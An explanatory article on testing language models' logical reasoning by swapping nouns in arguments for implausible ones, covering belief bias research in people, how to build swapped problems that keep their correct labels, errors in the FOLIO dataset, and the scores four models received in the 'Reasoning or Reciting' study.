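# Swapping Nouns for Implausible Ones as a Test of Logical Reasoning in Language Models

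## What swapping the nouns in an argument is meant to test

Swapping nouns tests how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handles logical arguments. The tester asks the model a question about an argument involving familiar things, then replaces some of the nouns so that the statements become absurd and asks the same question again. The correct answer stays the same, so if the model does worse on the absurd version, something besides logic was probably helping it with the familiar one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made the test well known, but the idea is much older. It comes from how logicians define a good argument, and psychologists tried a very similar test on people decades before there were language models to test.

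### Validity and truth

An argument has premises, which are the statements it starts from, and a conclusion. The premises entail the conclusion if it is impossible for them to be true and the conclusion false. Logicians call such an argument valid. Here is one:

*All corgis are mammals. All mammals are animals. Therefore, all corgis are animals.*

Now put "reptiles" for "mammals" and "plants" for "animals", each wherever it occurs:

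*All corgis are reptiles. All reptiles are plants. Therefore, all corgis are plants.*

All three statements are now false, but the argument is still valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives another valid argument with false premises: if every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then every toaster is a time-travel device. An argument is "sound" if it is valid and its premises are true, so the mammal version is sound but the reptile version is not.

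The conclusion still follows from the premises after the nouns change because it depends on the argument's form. Replacing the nouns with letters shows that form: all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C. Words like "all", "some", "no" and "not" are part of the form. In the standard account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* puts it, a valid argument is valid "no matter what the nonlogical vocabulary means".

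A noun swap is a fair test only for arguments whose conclusions follow from their form alone. Some good inferences also depend on what their nouns mean. If Peter is the son of Greg's mother's brother, then Peter is Greg's cousin, but that follows from the meaning of "cousin". If "dentist" replaces "cousin", the conclusion no longer follows.

Logicians swap nouns to expose bad arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two arguments of the same form. The first says that all popes live at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Every statement in it was true when he was alive, so the argument can seem good. The second says that basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. Its false conclusion shows that the form they share is invalid. When testers swap nouns for a language model, they already know whether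 the argument is valid, and they are testing the model's reasoning.

### Three possible answers

Most tests of this kind offer three answers instead of a plain valid or invalid. These are the entailment labels, and Wu and colleagues word them as "necessarily true", "necessarily false" and "neither". Given the premises about corgis, mammals and animals:

- "All corgis are animals" is necessarily true.
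- "Some corgis are not animals" is necessarily false, because the premises rule it out.
- "All animals are corgis" is neither. It is false in the real world, but these two premises leave it open.

The labels stay the same when the nouns change. In the reptile version, "all corgis are plants" is labeled necessarily true and "some corgis are not plants" is labeled necessarily false, even though no real corgi is a plant.

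*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a collection of logic problems from which Wu and colleagues drew theirs, uses the names True, False and Unknown for the same labels. One of its problems lists six types of wild turkey and states that Tom is a wild turkey but belongs to none of the first five. The statement that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey, the sixth type, is therefore True, and the statement that he is an Eastern wild turkey, one of the first five, is False. The statement that Joey is a wild turkey is Unknown because no premise mentions Joey. The usual terms elsewhere in language research are entailment, contradiction and neutral.

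### Two senses of "the conclusion is unchanged"

People often describe the swap as leaving the conclusion unchanged. This can mean two things, and a reader who confuses them will misread results.

Every noun-swap test requires the correct answer to stay the same, since otherwise the two versions would be different problems. Only some tests also keep the conclusion the same word for word. In the corgi example, the conclusion changes from "all corgis are animals" to "all corgis are plants", and only the label, "necessarily true", stays the same.

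To keep the conclusion's wording as well, the tester would have to replace only a noun that the conclusion does not contain. For example, "All corgis are reptiles, all reptiles are animals, therefore all corgis are animals" has a false premise but a conclusion everyone believes. A model that ignored the premises and reported only whether the conclusion is true would get this version right and the version about plants wrong, so the result can depend on which noun the tester replaces.

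### From a gap to a claim about reasoning

If letters replace the nouns, the two corgi arguments become identical. Over many such pairs, a reasoner that used only form should therefore be equally accurate on the default versions (the originals, whose premises agree with common knowledge) and the swapped versions, apart from chance differences. The gap is the accuracy on the default versions minus the accuracy on the swapped ones. A model that got 90% of the default versions right and 75% of the swapped ones would have a gap of 15 percentage points, which would be evidence that content, not just form, had affected its answers.

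Wu and colleagues expect a general procedure to give comparable scores under usual and unusual conditions, and a procedure fitted to the usual conditions to give lower scores under unusual ones, if the two versions are about equally hard in other respects. They apply this to arithmetic and chess as well as logic. For logic, they add that whether the premises are true in the real world should not affect whether a robust model answers correctly.

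This is a fairly modest inference. The imaginary model with the 15-point gap still got 75% of the absurd problems right, while guessing among three labels would get about 33%, so it would be wrong to say that the model cannot reason. Wu and colleagues also treat reasoning and reciting as compatible. The absence of a gap does not prove much on its own either, because a model that guessed at random would also have no gap.

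Absurd problems, such as working out whether corgis are plants, stand in for reasoning that users do need. Users ask models what follows from a hypothesis they do not believe, or what a character could do under the laws of magic in a novel. They paste in the rules of an unfamiliar game, or a new finding that contradicts the textbooks the model learned from. In all of these cases the user wants to know what follows from the premises supplied, and a model that falls back on what it learned in training will give a fluent answer to a different question. Wu and colleagues grant that a model that could handle only the usual conditions would still be useful. However, it would be useful for less than its scores on ordinary problems suggest.

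### Where the idea comes from: belief bias in people

Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject of an argument influences how people judge its logic. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), which looks for such effects in both models and people, describes a famous case, the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over D and 7, but people tend to pick D and 3. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic is identical. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* credits Wason and Shapiro with discovering this content effect in 1971.

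The card rule is arbitrary, but there is nothing unbelievable about a card with a D and a 3 on it. Belief bias is the narrower content effect in which people accept or reject a conclusion according to whether they believe it, whatever the logic. The classic demonstration is *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories, like the one about corgis. Claims of belief bias in syllogisms went back to 1928, but Evans and colleagues thought most of the earlier studies were open to criticism. A rival explanation was that people misread "all A are B" as "all B are A" and then reasoned soundly from the misreading. Evans and colleagues therefore used premises with "no" and "some", which mean the same thing when reversed. For example, "no cigarettes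 are inexpensive" means the same as "no inexpensive things are cigarettes".

One of their valid problems had the premises "No cigarettes are inexpensive" and "Some addictive things are inexpensive". It follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is easy to believe. They swapped the two nouns to make a valid problem with an unbelievable conclusion. Its premises were "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive", from which it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive. They made the invalid problems by pairing each conclusion with the other problem's premises.

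In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates each solved four problems, one of each kind, on four different topics. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words written like newspaper articles. The students were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage who said "yes" in this experiment and the next two. If everyone reasoned perfectly, the percentages would be 100, 100, 0 and 0.

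| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In Experiment 1, 92% of the students accepted a believable conclusion whether or not it followed from the premises. Logic made a difference when the conclusion was unbelievable, with 46% accepting it when it followed and 8% when it did not. The later experiments addressed some obvious objections. In the second, the pattern held both for a group that saw the bare premises without the article and for another that did not have to explain its answers. The bias also remained in the third, where Evans and colleagues tightened the instructions to "if, and only if" the conclusion follows and repeated the point at the end.

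The effect of belief was consistently stronger on the invalid problems. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may feel free to go with belief when the premises leave the matter open. The invalid conclusions in their problems did not follow from the premises but did not contradict them either, so the right label would have been "neither". They also could not rule out that belief had influenced answers more in one direction than in the other, because other people had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

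They also had many of the students think aloud. On valid problems with unbelievable conclusions, students who talked only about the conclusion went with their beliefs 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who worked from the premises to the conclusion.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. A reviewer pointed out that this makes it hard to tell whether people were put off by the conclusion or by the strange premises. Evans and colleagues thought it was mainly the conclusion, because most of their subjects started there. Noun swaps that turn corgis into plants raise the same doubt, and a single total score cannot resolve it.

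### Congruent and incongruent problems

Researchers now often sort problems by whether logic and belief point to the same answer. A problem is congruent if its conclusion is valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable, and incongruent if logic and belief conflict. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) uses these terms and counts a conclusion as believable if it is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses "plausible" to mean the same thing. The examples below are from Poddar and colleagues.

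| Combination | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | Congruent |
| Valid, unbelievable | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk | Incongruent |
| Invalid, believable | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | Incongruent |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects | Congruent |

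When the problems are sorted this way, the students in the 1983 study look much worse than their overall scores suggest. In Experiment 1 they got 92% of the congruent problems right and 27% of the incongruent ones. In Experiment 2 the figures were 87% and 48%.

The corgi swap turns a congruent problem into an incongruent one, because the argument stays valid while its conclusion goes from true to false. A swap can also make a problem easier. The arguments about roses and mice have the same invalid form, but replacing roses with mice makes the conclusion absurd, so anyone who rejects it out of disbelief will be right. The version in which corgis are reptiles and reptiles are animals stays congruent despite its false premise, because the sorting ignores whether the premises are true. A test that mixes valid and invalid arguments without keeping track of congruence can show a small average gap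 even when a model's beliefs affect many of its answers.

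## Writing swapped problems whose correct answer stays the same

A difference in accuracy between the original and swapped problems is evidence about a model only if both versions of each problem have the same correct answer. Suppose a careless swap turns a "necessarily true" problem into a "neither" problem and the tester keeps the old label. A model that reasons perfectly will then lose a point on the swapped version and look as if it depends on familiar content. A short proof shows which swaps preserve the correct answer, but it applies to logical formulas, and most mistakes occur in the English wording.

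### Why a consistent swap is safe

"All corgis are plants" follows from "all corgis are reptiles" and "all reptiles are plants", just as "all corgis are animals" follows from "all corgis are mammals" and "all mammals are animals". If the reptile argument were invalid, there would be a possible world where both its premises are true but some corgi is not a plant. We could leave that world unchanged and call its reptiles "mammals" and its plants "animals". In the new words, all corgis would be mammals and all mammals would be animals, but some corgi would not be an animal. This is impossible because the mammal argument is valid, so no such world exists.

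First-order logic, the standard formal language for words like "all", "some" and "not", makes this exact. A noun becomes a predicate, a symbol that is true of some things and false of others. "All corgis are mammals" becomes ∀x (Corgi(x) → Mammal(x)), or "for every x, if x is a corgi, then x is a mammal". A predicate's arity is the number of things it takes, so Corgi(x) has arity one and Owns(x, y), for "x owns y", has arity two. An interpretation is a collection of things and a choice of which ones each predicate is true of. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true.

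A uniform substitution s replaces each predicate P everywhere in the problem with a predicate s(P) of the same arity. This turns a sentence A into s(A).

*If the premises entail C, the swapped premises entail s(C).* Let M be any interpretation that makes the swapped premises true. Let M′ be an interpretation over the same things, in which each predicate P is true of exactly what s(P) is true of in M. Any sentence A differs from s(A) only in its predicates, so A has the same truth value in M′ as s(A) has in M. The original premises are therefore true in M′. Since they entail C, C is also true in M′, so s(C) is true in M.

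This also covers "necessarily false", since that label means the premises entail "not C". The label "neither" further requires s to be one-to-one, meaning it never gives two predicates the same replacement.

*If s is one-to-one and the premises entail neither C nor "not C", the swapped premises entail neither s(C) nor "not s(C)".* A one-to-one substitution has an inverse, which is also a uniform substitution. If the swapped premises entailed s(C), swapping back would show that the original premises entail C, which they do not. The same argument rules out "not s(C)".

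Here is what can happen without that condition:

*All corgis are dogs. All poodles are mammals. Therefore, all corgis are mammals.*

The conclusion is true in the real world, but nothing in the premises connects dogs with mammals, so the right label is "neither". Now put "teapots" for both "dogs" and "poodles":

*All corgis are teapots. All teapots are mammals. Therefore, all corgis are mammals.*

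The conclusion is now necessarily true, because merging the two nouns supplied the missing connection.

### How a swap goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to miss an occurrence of the noun being replaced. If the tester changes "mammals" to "reptiles" in only one premise, the premises become "All corgis are reptiles" and "All mammals are animals". The correct answer for the conclusion "All corgis are animals" then changes from "necessarily true" to "neither".

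Search-and-replace also misses irregular plurals. "All mice are rodents" and "Squeak is a mouse" entail that Squeak is a rodent. If "teapots" replaces "mice" but "mouse" stays, that conclusion no longer follows.

Synonyms of the swapped noun are easy to miss. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a FOLIO problem about Istanbul that calls the same kind of object "vehicle registration plates", "plates" and "license plate". In the problem, plates that do not begin with 34 are not from Istanbul, and Tom's license plate begins with 35, so the statement that his license plate is from Istanbul is False. If a tester changed every "license plate" to "teapot" but overlooked "plates", the problem would have no rule about which teapots come from Istanbul, and the answer would become Unknown.

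Another mistake is to pick a new noun that the problem already contains. Suppose Rex is a corgi, all corgis are mammals, and no mammals are reptiles. It follows that Rex is not a reptile. Replacing "mammals" with "reptiles" produces the premise "no reptiles are reptiles", while the other premises now imply that Rex is a reptile. Contradictory premises entail everything, so these entail both that Rex is a reptile and that he is not. Exchanging the two nouns avoids the problem because the replacement is one-to-one.

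A label can also depend on something that the problem never states. In another FOLIO problem from Olausson and colleagues' paper, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and Harry has read the book "Walden". FOLIO labels "Harry is smarter than before" True. No premise states that Harry is a person, though any reader would assume it. If "person" is changed to "teapot", nobody will assume that Harry is a teapot. The proof above still holds, because the conclusion never followed from the written premises alone. Adding the premise "Harry is a person" before swapping anything fixes the problem.

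The meanings of the new nouns can change a problem's correct answer. "Max is a baker" leaves open whether Max is a cyclist, but if the swap turns "baker" into "bachelor" and "cyclist" into "husband", the first statement rules out the second, even though the problem's form is the same. Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, points out this fault in earlier computer-generated problems, including a collection that treated 379 adjectives as unrelated even though both "ugly" and "ugliest" were among them. For his own problems, Sileo had GPT-4 suggest 150 predicates that neither imply nor rule out one another, such as "enjoys wildlife photography" and "owns a smart tv", and then removed the errors.

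"Either ... or" is a subtler case. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds", which may or may not allow a pet to be both. This ambiguity hardly matters with monkeys and birds, since no animal is both, but it matters when the nouns are swapped for "gifts" and "ornaments", because a gift can also be an ornament. Some readers, if told that one of the pets is a gift, will conclude that it is not an ornament, and others will leave the question open.

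### FOLIO and the errors in it

FOLIO is a natural source of default versions because it pairs each English sentence with a first-order formula. It has about 1,430 conclusions spread over 487 sets of premises. Students and researchers trained in logic wrote the sentences and formulas, and the whole project took 980 hours.

The writers took the topics for 304 of the sets from random Wikipedia pages. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who built FOLIO, generated templates for the other 183 by chaining syllogisms ("All M are P. All S are M ..."), and the writers filled in the nouns. Most conclusions in the template problems need five to eight premises, compared with one to five in the Wikipedia problems. In principle, a tester can easily swap the nouns in a template problem by filling in the template again.

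However, the templates draw on the 24 syllogisms that traditional logic counts as valid, and nine of those are valid only if the categories have members. From "all corgis are mammals" and "all mammals are animals", traditional logic allows "some corgis are animals". First-order logic does not, because the premises would also be true if there were no corgis. Readers know that corgis exist, so they will probably accept the conclusion without noticing the difference, but they may not accept it once "corgis" is replaced with "unicorns". Adding the premise "there are corgis" before the swap makes the conclusion valid in both logics.

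Default premises also have to agree with common knowledge. Han and colleagues screened every set of premises, found factual errors or biased content in 39.2% of them, and rewrote those. Some of the rewrites limit a claim instead of correcting it, as in "All science fiction that Dan knows comes from an imaginative process". Such premises work poorly for a noun swap because a reader who doesn't know Dan cannot tell whether the new version is false. The team also added common knowledge that the writers had left out, such as the rule that if place A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Finally, they ran a program to check the labels against the formulas.

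Olausson and colleagues still found faults in 22 of the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set, which researchers usually use for testing. In eight of them, the published label did not match the one that followed from FOLIO's own formulas. Four had unbalanced parentheses, and ten had a different number of formulas than premises.

Brunello and colleagues made a fuller check of the validation set, with two reviewers reading 73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions. They judged 42.5% of the premise sets to have incorrect formulas, a figure that is high partly because a set of about six premises counts as incorrect if any one formula is wrong. Fewer labels were wrong, and the reviewers corrected 17 of them, or about 8.4% of the conclusions. When the team ran the original formulas through the automatic solver Z3, it returned a different label from the published one 18% of the time, mostly because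 of the incorrect formulas. In about 2% of cases, the published label depended on unstated background knowledge, as in the problem about Harry.

They have released corrected formulas and labels, with the missing knowledge written out where a label depends on it, and a tester should start from those. The corrections cover only the validation set. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists seven problems with similar annotation errors in the much larger training set, found while examining models' answers.

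Only some of these errors affect the gap. If a label is simply wrong, a perfect reasoner loses a point on both versions, so the difference between the scores stays the same. Labels that rest on unstated knowledge are more of a concern. A sensible reasoner gets the default version right by filling in the obvious fact, then loses the point on the swapped version, where the fact is no longer obvious. Two such problems in a set of 100 could produce a two-point gap in a model whose reasoning is sound.

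### Which nouns to replace

Once the default problems are sound, the tester has to choose which nouns to change. In the syllogism about corgis, "mammals" is the middle noun, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. "Corgis" and "animals" are the end nouns. The conclusion is necessarily true in every row of the table.

| What changes | Resulting syllogism | Is the conclusion believable? |
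|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All corgis are mammals; all mammals are animals; so all corgis are animals | Yes |
| Middle noun | All corgis are teapots; all teapots are animals; so all corgis are animals | Yes |
| End nouns | All pianos are mammals; all mammals are plants; so all pianos are plants | No |
| Order of the categories | All animals are mammals; all mammals are corgis; so all animals are corgis | No |
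| All nouns, to invented words | All wugs are daxes; all daxes are feps; so all wugs are feps | No belief either way |
| All nouns, to letters | All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C | No belief either way |

Replacing only the middle noun makes the premises false and leaves the conclusion unchanged. This can detect a model that rejects an argument because its premises are untrue. But a model that judges an argument only by its conclusion still answers correctly, so a tester who used only this swap might find no gap in accuracy even in a model with a severe belief bias.

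Replacing the end nouns can catch both faults but does not distinguish them. To help tell them apart, the tester can swap the middle noun and the end nouns separately in the same default problems. If accuracy holds up when the middle noun changes but falls when the end nouns change, the unbelievable conclusion is the more likely cause.

A model that reported only whether the conclusion is true in the real world would never answer "neither", so it would get every "neither" problem wrong in both versions, and those problems would add nothing to its gap. A test made up mostly of "neither" problems will therefore understate this kind of bias. A test still needs some of them, because otherwise a model could do well without ever recognizing that premises leave a question open.

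Reversing the order of the categories keeps the same three words, so strange vocabulary cannot cause a drop in accuracy. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) builds problems this way from nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. But "all mammals are corgis" reverses the true sentence "all corgis are mammals." A model might misread it as the true one, which would be a failure of reading more than of logic.

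Problems with invented words or letters are not swapped versions in the usual sense, because their premises are not implausible, but they are useful as a third condition. If a model scores 90% on default problems, 85% with invented words and 70% on implausible problems, familiar content seems to add about 5 points to its score and implausible content seems to subtract 15. Without the invented-word score, the tester would see only a 20-point gap and could not separate the two effects.

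Invented words may be harder for a model to keep track of than real ones, regardless of the logic. Replacing nouns with letters makes a problem look like a textbook exercise, so a model may apply rules it would not apply to ordinary prose. A high score with letters is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles arguments in ordinary English.

### Checking a pair of problems

Sileo assigns all three labels with Vampire, a theorem prover (a program that searches for a proof that some formulas contradict one another). If the premises contradict the denial of the conclusion, the conclusion is necessarily true. If they contradict the conclusion, it is necessarily false. Otherwise the answer is "neither". He also discards any problem whose premises contradict each other, which would exclude the one where no reptiles are reptiles.

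A tester can combine the prover with human checks as follows:

1. Translate the default problem into formulas, and add any premise that the label silently depends on.
2. Run the prover on these formulas and compare its answer with the label.
3. List the replacements, make sure that no two nouns share one and that no new noun is already in the problem (unless the two are trading places), and apply the list to the formulas.
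4. Write the swapped English from the new formulas.
5. Translate the swapped English back into logic without looking at the earlier formulas, and run the prover on the result.
6. Give both English versions to a second person, who answers them without seeing the labels.

The fifth step is needed because a forgotten plural or synonym is in the English sentences, and only a fresh translation of those sentences will expose it. Running the prover on the formulas from the third step instead would be nearly worthless as a check on the English, because it would only confirm what the proof already guarantees, that a one-to-one substitution in the formulas preserves the answer.

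A prover that runs out of time has not shown that the answer is "neither", because on some first-order problems it can search forever without finding a contradiction. It is better to find two interpretations that make the premises true, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. Programs such as Mace4 search for these, and a person can usually find them by hand for short problems about categories.

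Translation is the weakest part of the procedure, especially if a language model does it. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reports that the prover Prover9 could not process 341 of 2,040 translations made with one method and 366 of 2,040 made with another. Common causes were missing parentheses and predicates that changed arity partway through a problem. These errors are easy to notice because the prover stops, but it can also accept a wrong translation. Olausson and colleagues describe a problem in which all squares have four sides and all four-sided things are shapes. GPT-3.5 translated "have four sides" and "four-sided" as two separate predicates, so the prover accepted the formulas but returned "Uncertain" for "all squares are shapes", which follows from the original premises.

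The second reader should know some logic. On FOLIO's test problems, college students familiar with first-order logic agreed with the labels 96% of the time, compared with 62% for high school and community college students. Wu and colleagues had one author rewrite their premises by hand and another verify the result. Even skilled readers differ. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers at first disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and about whether the English was ambiguous in 10.2%, but they settled every case by discussion.

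For large collections, Brunello and colleagues suggest having a language model flag suspicious formulas for people to read first. With their best model, reviewing about 20% of the FOLIO entries was enough to make 90% of the formulas correct. This saves a lot of work when cleaning up thousands of training examples, but it isn't accurate enough for measuring a gap of a few points. A noun-swap test of 100 pairs is small enough for two people to read in full.

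## The Reasoning or Reciting problems and what four models scored

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave four language models the same 81 logic problems in a default and a swapped version. Every model did worse on the swapped versions. GPT-4, the best of the four, got 80 of the default problems and 67 of the swapped ones right when prompted to think step by step. All four models are long out of date, but the 81 pairs still matter because later studies have tested newer models on them. The way Wu and colleagues picked the pairs affects how any score on them should be interpreted.

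### A task and its world

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function *f_w*: *X* → *Y*, which turns an input from *X* into an output in *Y* under a "world" *w*. The world is the set of conditions that the task takes for granted. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in a base-ten world but 100 in a base-nine world. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in a model's training text. Any other world counts as counterfactual, even a familiar one such as base nine. Wu and colleagues do not claim that base nine was missing from the models' training data.

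The usual way to test whether a system has learned a task is to give it inputs it has never seen. This is hard with a model trained on a large part of the web, because its training text may have included the test problems and their answers. Wu and colleagues instead keep the inputs and change the assumptions behind the task, for example by asking for sums in base nine, where a model would get little help from memorized sums in base ten. They call it overfitting when a model does worse under the new assumptions because its procedure fits only the default ones.

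A model could also fail because it did not understand the description of the new world. Each task therefore has a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on that world. For base nine, the model must give the number that follows a given one. A model that puts 19 after 18 is still counting in base ten, since the next number in base nine is 20.

Four of the other ten tasks involved arithmetic or code: adding two-digit numbers in unusual bases, predicting what Python programs print when list positions are numbered from one instead of zero, writing programs under that same rule, and writing code that draws objects upside down or sideways. The two music tasks were fingering chords on a retuned guitar or ukulele and naming notes of famous melodies in other keys. The two game tasks were judging whether chess openings are legal when knights and bishops have swapped places,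 and completing a set in the card game SET with one rule changed. The last two tasks were finding the subject and verb in English with a changed word order, and locating objects in a room after the compass directions have moved.

The logic task fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because its premises describe the changed world and its correct answer stays the same. A model could therefore be right by matching a swapped problem to the original and repeating the original answer. In most of the other tasks, the correct answer changes with the world. For addition, Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that ignores the new base gets the sum wrong.

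### What 1,204 unaltered problems showed

Wu and colleagues also looked for the influence of content in FOLIO without swapping any words. They used the 1,204 problems in the training and development sets. Most of FOLIO agrees with common sense, but some premises are impossible to judge on their own, such as one stating that John can make meals that are popular at the party. The researchers asked each model whether each premise and each conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and called the answers the model's beliefs.

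They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome here was whether the model gave the right entailment label. In its usual form, such a regression is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*N* + *b*₂*T* + *b*₃*F* + *b*₄*U* + *b*₅*M*

where *p* is the probability that the model answers the problem correctly and *N* is the number of premises. *T*, *F* and *U* are the shares of the premises that the model called true, false and uncertain. *M* is 1 if the model's belief about the conclusion matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A positive coefficient means that the model tends to be right more often as that feature increases. For a model that reasoned from form alone, beliefs about the premises and conclusion would not help to predict its accuracy, and their coefficients would be zero.

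All four models were right more often when more of the premises were true, and less often when more were false or uncertain. They were also right more often when their belief about the conclusion matched the label, which Wu and colleagues read as a tendency to judge the conclusion by itself and ignore the premises. The team refitted the regression on 1,000 random resamples of the problems to see how stable the coefficients were, and most of the trends were statistically significant. They draw no conclusion from the number of premises.

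The results for true, false and uncertain premises are partly redundant, because the three shares always add up to one. The result for the conclusion is separate, and of these results it most closely resembles belief bias in people.

Clumsy rewriting cannot explain the pattern, since nobody had rewritten these problems. But the regression compares different problems, which may differ in more than believability. A problem about John's party may require more steps, or have more tangled sentences, than a problem about geography, and counting the premises accounts for only some of these differences. A noun swap controls for them better because it compares each problem with an altered copy of itself.

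### How Wu and colleagues chose the 81

Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises by hand because making them absurd without changing the answer was too difficult to automate. They rewrote only a small part of FOLIO, and the regression guided their choice. They took every problem that met two conditions:

- GPT-4 believed all of its premises.
- GPT-4's belief about the conclusion matched the entailment label.

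Only 81 of the 1,204 problems, about 7%, met the criterion. A single premise about what John can cook would have been enough to exclude a problem.

Because of this rule, a high default score for GPT-4 is almost no evidence that it can reason. A responder could ignore the premises and answer "necessarily true" if GPT-4 called the conclusion true, "necessarily false" if GPT-4 called it false, and "neither" if GPT-4 was uncertain. As long as GPT-4's beliefs stayed the same from one occasion to the next, this responder would get all 81 default problems right.

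On the swapped versions, the imaginary responder would call "all corgis are plants" necessarily false when the premises make it necessarily true, and "some corgis are not plants" necessarily true when the premises rule it out. It might still answer some of the "neither" problems correctly. The selection rule allows those only if GPT-4 was uncertain about the conclusion, such as whether Joey is a wild turkey. If the swapped conclusion is that Joey is some other kind of animal, the responder will still be uncertain, and "neither" will still be the correct answer.

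So nearly all the information about the model's logical reasoning comes from the swapped score, while the default score mainly shows that the model understood the question and could answer in the right form. The gap on these 81 problems is also not an estimate of how much unfamiliar content lowers a model's score in general, because Wu and colleagues picked default problems where GPT-4's beliefs helped it as much as possible. Beliefs help less on an ordinary sample of FOLIO, so a swap would probably lower the score less.

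The rule also makes it risky to rank the four models by the size of their gaps. The other three models may not have believed everything that GPT-4 did, in which case the default problems suited them less well.

The selection rule also would not remove FOLIO problems whose labels depend on unstated knowledge, and these problems can create a gap even for a sound reasoner. If everyone knows that a conclusion is true, GPT-4 will classify it as true whether or not the written premises prove it. Wu and colleagues used a corrected version of FOLIO that was not yet public and may have fixed some of these faults.

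### The prompts

The four models were the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and Google's PaLM-2. Google had not opened the largest PaLM-2 to the public, so the team used the second largest. They also tried some open-source models, but dropped them because many of their replies could not be read as answers. They set the temperature to zero, so each model always produced its most probable next word.

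The prompt for the logic test starts with "Consider the following premises:", followed by the premises in quotation marks. Next is a question, beginning "Assuming no other commonsense or world knowledge", about whether a given sentence is "necessarily true, necessarily false, or neither". The last instruction is to end the response with one of those three labels. For step-by-step prompting, the team inserted "Let's think step by step" just before this instruction. The prompts for default and swapped problems differed only in the problem itself, and none included worked examples.

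A model that answers from general knowledge is therefore violating an explicit instruction. The default versions don't reveal this, because general knowledge and logic lead to the same label there.

The comprehension check starts with the same premises and the same instruction to set world knowledge aside. The model must then choose exactly one of two sentences as definitely true. One is a swapped premise, such as "All corgis are reptiles", and the other is the premise it replaced, "All corgis are mammals". The two appear in random order. The team ran a separate check for each of the 310 premises they had changed, almost four per problem.

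The right sentence is in the prompt word for word, so a model can pass these checks by finding the matching text. Passing does not show that the model will use the odd premise when it has to combine that premise with others. Wu and colleagues say the checks test only surface understanding, and that they relied on intuition to design them.

Wu and colleagues made up the corgi premises to illustrate the format because the corrected FOLIO was still private. The example is not one of the 81 problems.

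### The scores

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model answered correctly. The gaps are in percentage points, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Default | Swapped | Gap | Default, step by step | Swapped, step by step | Gap, step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.8 | 74.1 | 20 | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16 | 97.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0 | 43.2 | 36 | 65.4 | 42.0 | 23 | 90.3 |
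| Claude v1.3 | 27.2 | 16.0 | 11 | 40.7 | 17.3 | 23 | 55.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 17 | 88.9 | 74.1 | 15 | 70.6 |

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 missed one of the 81 default problems and 14 of the swapped versions. Guessing among the three labels would get about 27 right, so GPT-4 must have relied a good deal on the premises to get 67 swapped versions right. The 13 additional errors are evidence that content mattered too, although with only 81 problems, chance could have contributed a fair amount to the difference.

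Failure to register the odd premises probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 lost those 13 problems, because it failed only eight of the 310 comprehension checks. Even if each failure had made it get a different problem wrong, that would account for only eight of the 13, or eight of 16 without step-by-step prompting.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for GPT-3.5. It failed 30 checks, and its default and swapped scores differed by 29 problems without step-by-step prompting and 19 with it. In the worst case, those failures could account for the whole difference. That would be quite a coincidence, since GPT-3.5 probably failed more than one check on some problems, but the scores alone do not rule it out.

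A model's gap can shrink without its swapped score improving. Step-by-step prompting cut GPT-3.5's gap from 36 points to 23 because its default score fell from 64 problems to 53. Its swapped score went from 35 problems to 34. With the same prompting, GPT-4 solved seven more swapped problems and PaLM-2 solved six more.

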